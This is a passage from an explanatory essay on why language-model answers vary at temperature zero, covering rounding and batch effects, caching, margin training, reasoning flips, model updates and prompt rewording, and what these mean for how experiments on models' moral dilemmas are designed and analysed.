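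Rounding differences on the server affect a one-token choice about as much as sampling at a temperature of 0.03. Helzner's estimates for GPT-4o suggested that a source of noise remained at temperature zero and was about as large as the noise from sampling at 0.8. Rounding during the final choice is far too small to explain that noise, but it could have had a larger effect by changing the assessments that GPT-4o wrote before choosing.

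If the model favours whichever option comes first by the 2.5 logits used earlier, the flips would occur near 2.5 and 25 people rather than at eight, because those are the points where its answer switches under the two orders.

Fu and colleagues looked at what happens to the probabilities before any token is chosen. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other requests and recorded the probabilities at temperature one. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8. The softmax formula explains this. For two answers, a small change δ in the gap changes a probability p by approximately

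p(1 − p)δ/T

With δ = 0.05 at temperature one, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 1.25 percentage points and a probability of 0.99 by about 0.05 points. Fu and colleagues conclude that the effect on sampled text is probably not negligible. That may be true of long texts, but in a one-token choice, a shift of 1.25 points is small compared with the 5-point standard error of a hundred answers. The effect grows as the temperature falls, and at T = 0.1 the same disturbance moves a probability of 0.5 to about 0.62.

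Fu and colleagues point out that rounding can reverse the order of the tokens, which temperature preserves. A constant shift in the gap would therefore also move the midpoint slightly. In the running example, a shift of 0.05 logits changes the exchange rate from 8 people to about 7.8 or 8.2.

### Training for wider margins

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to make near-ties rarer. While training Qwen2.5 0.5B on school mathematics problems, they added a penalty whenever the gap between the top two tokens was smaller than a chosen margin. Compared with ordinary training on the same problems, a margin of 1.5 logits reduced the number of changed tokens by 35%, from 197 to 128, and the share of replies that differed at any point between batch sizes from 53.8% to 38.1%. It also reduced accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%.

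The remaining flips happened at the same gaps as before, typically 0.125 logits, because training doesn't change the hardware's rounding. The benefit disappeared on programming problems, which weren't part of the training. The training experiments used only models with up to about half a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the models used in studies of values.

For an experimenter, this fix might be worse than the problem, because it would make the model more predictable by changing its choice curve. If training held "keep" and "break" at least 1.5 logits apart at every level of the stakes, the share of "break" answers at temperature one would jump from 18% or less to 82% or more at the midpoint.

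### Repeated calls that aren't independent

The usual standard errors assume that every answer is an independent draw, but under greedy decoding the answers may depend on a few server states. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe the disturbance as a small set of possible calculation paths. In their tests, batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same overall statistics.

Suppose that at n = 8 the gap is 0.03 logits when the server is quiet and −0.03 when it is busy. A hundred calls at night would all return "break", and a hundred at noon would all return "keep". An experimenter who pooled the 200 answers would see an even split and calculate a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, but there were only two independent observations, one for each server state. If the experimenter sends many copies of a question at once, the copies may make up most of the batch and so affect the answer.

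Caching can also let one call affect later ones. Servers often store their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. LMSYS lists this as a second cause of variation at temperature zero, because it can change how the software groups the additions. The first of a hundred identical calls might therefore be computed differently from the other ninety-nine.

The length of the text can also matter. In one test, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 8 and 16 disturbed about 54% of the gaps when the text was 384 tokens long, and none when it was 512 tokens long. Adding a paragraph to a dilemma could therefore make its answers look stable only because the text is longer.

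A few repeats are also a poor test of whether answers vary. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch, and in a batch of eight the reply changed from the 58th token onwards. When Verma repeated the comparison five times with the same model, every reply was the same.

An experimenter who can't control the server should spread the calls over several days and present the levels of stakes in random order, so that a busy hour doesn't affect only one level. Comparing results across separate sessions gives a more accurate estimate of the uncertainty than treating every answer as independent.

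### One early flip in a long passage

When a model reasons before answering, a near-tie anywhere in the reasoning can change the verdict. If tokens change independently at the rates from *MarginGate*, a 100-token passage has a 26% to 73% chance of containing at least one changed token, and a 500-token passage has a 78% to 99.9% chance. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, more than 90% of one reasoning model's solutions to mathematics problems diverged at some point across the 12 set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

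Many of these changes don't affect the verdict, since two differently worded arguments can reach the same conclusion. But suppose that at n = 32, "Trust" and "People" are nearly tied as the first word of the reasoning. If "Trust" leads to an argument for keeping the confidence and "People" to an argument for breaking it, the verdict will depend on how busy the server is. If the model answered immediately, the gap between its two answers would be 3 logits, far too large for rounding to reverse. Reasoning can therefore make verdicts flip well away from the midpoint, which may explain why some models in the insider-trading sweep gave mixed results at temperature zero.

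The share of replies giving each answer at temperature zero isn't the model's probability for that answer. In the Feynman test, the server produced "New York City" in 0.8% of the replies. If the disturbance was no larger than about 0.4 logits, as nearly all were in the small Qwen model, sampling at temperature one would have picked "New York City" in at least 40% of the cases where it picked one of the two continuations. Variation at temperature zero shows that there is a near-tie somewhere, but how often each answer appears depends on the mix of batches.

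Yuan and colleagues warn that numerical error can also inflate the spread in sampled answers and so exaggerate a model's uncertainty. Their evidence is weak. They sampled answers to the 30 competition problems at a temperature of 0.7 and compared average accuracy across set-ups. With 16 answers per problem, the standard deviations were all below 1.9 percentage points, and chance alone could produce up to 2.3. With 64 answers, they were all below 0.9 points, and chance could produce up to 1.1. A rounding error during sampling may replace one random answer with another without making the answers more varied.

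Direct evidence on moral verdicts is limited. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) put 100 scenarios to five models three times each, with and without extended reasoning. Depending on the model and mode, the yes-or-no verdict changed between repeats on 0 to 7 scenarios, and the ethical theory the model named as its own changed on 4 to 22. Some models ran at temperature zero and others at their provider's default, so part of this variation may come from ordinary sampling.

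### Updates and rewordings

Answers can also change because the model has changed. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a provider may replace a model without changing its name, and that OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with its replies to help users notice changes. An update would typically change the answers from a particular date onwards and could move the midpoint by any amount. With one-token answers, batch effects would instead make the model alternate between the same two answers at stakes near the midpoint. Repeating the first day's questions at the end of the experiment helps distinguish an update from batch effects.

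Answers can also change when a provider keeps the same model but changes the software that runs it. When Verma switched between two programs for the same part of the calculation, more than half of Qwen3 8B's greedy solutions to 256 mathematics problems changed. Rerunning the same program changed fewer than 1%. With enough room to finish its solutions, the model scored 90.2% with one program and 92.6% with the other, so most of the changes in wording didn't affect whether the answer was correct.

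Rewording a dilemma changes the input, so it should affect answers even when the arithmetic is perfectly reproducible. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) tested eight models on value dilemmas at temperature zero. The models scored 91.7% to 98.6% for consistency on repeated runs. But when researchers told the same dilemma in five ways, a model gave the same answer to all five in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases.

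The second test is stricter because five answers have to agree. If the repeat score is the chance that two runs match, and errors are equally likely on every dilemma, run-to-run variation alone would cause disagreement in about 4% to 20% of the sets of five. The answers disagreed in 31% to 43% of sets, so wording had a large separate effect. Similarly, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports that differences between framings grew when researchers lowered the temperature from 0.7 to zero, as the earlier algebra predicts for close dilemmas.

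### Reproducible arithmetic with random sampling

Thinking Machines Lab treats variation at temperature zero as a fault that engineers should fix. Joshi and colleagues disagree, writing that "deterministic inference kills". They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over replies, and that returning one fixed reply hides this distribution. A safety test that looks at a single greedy reply could miss a harmful one that appears in 2% of samples. When a dilemma's stakes are varied in steps, greedy answers hide how gradually the model shifts from one choice to the other.

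This is a good argument against relying on greedy decoding, but arithmetic can be reproducible without it. SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero. It samples by adding Gumbel noise to the logits, generating the noise from a number called a seed. The same prompt and seed always produce the same reply, and varying the seed produces the full range of replies. An experimenter can draw a hundred answers at temperature one, and another laboratory can reproduce all of them with the same seeds, software and hardware.

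Joshi and colleagues themselves separate deliberate sampling from numerical error, and they most want a distribution that stays the same across seeds, hardware and batches. Batch-invariant arithmetic helps by removing one source of uncontrolled change. Their stronger objection is to the extra computing time. LMSYS recommends the slower batch-invariant mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and only the server's operator can switch it on. The extra time is trivial for an experiment with one-token answers, but it may not be for a busy commercial service.

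If a graded dilemma is run with the same seed at every level of the stakes, and the noise depends only on the seed and the token, the answer switches once from "keep" to "break", at a level that varies from seed to seed. The share of seeds that have switched still gives the correct choice curve, but the answers at different levels are no longer independent, so the standard errors from an ordinary logistic fit would be wrong. Using a new seed for every call, and recording it, avoids this problem.
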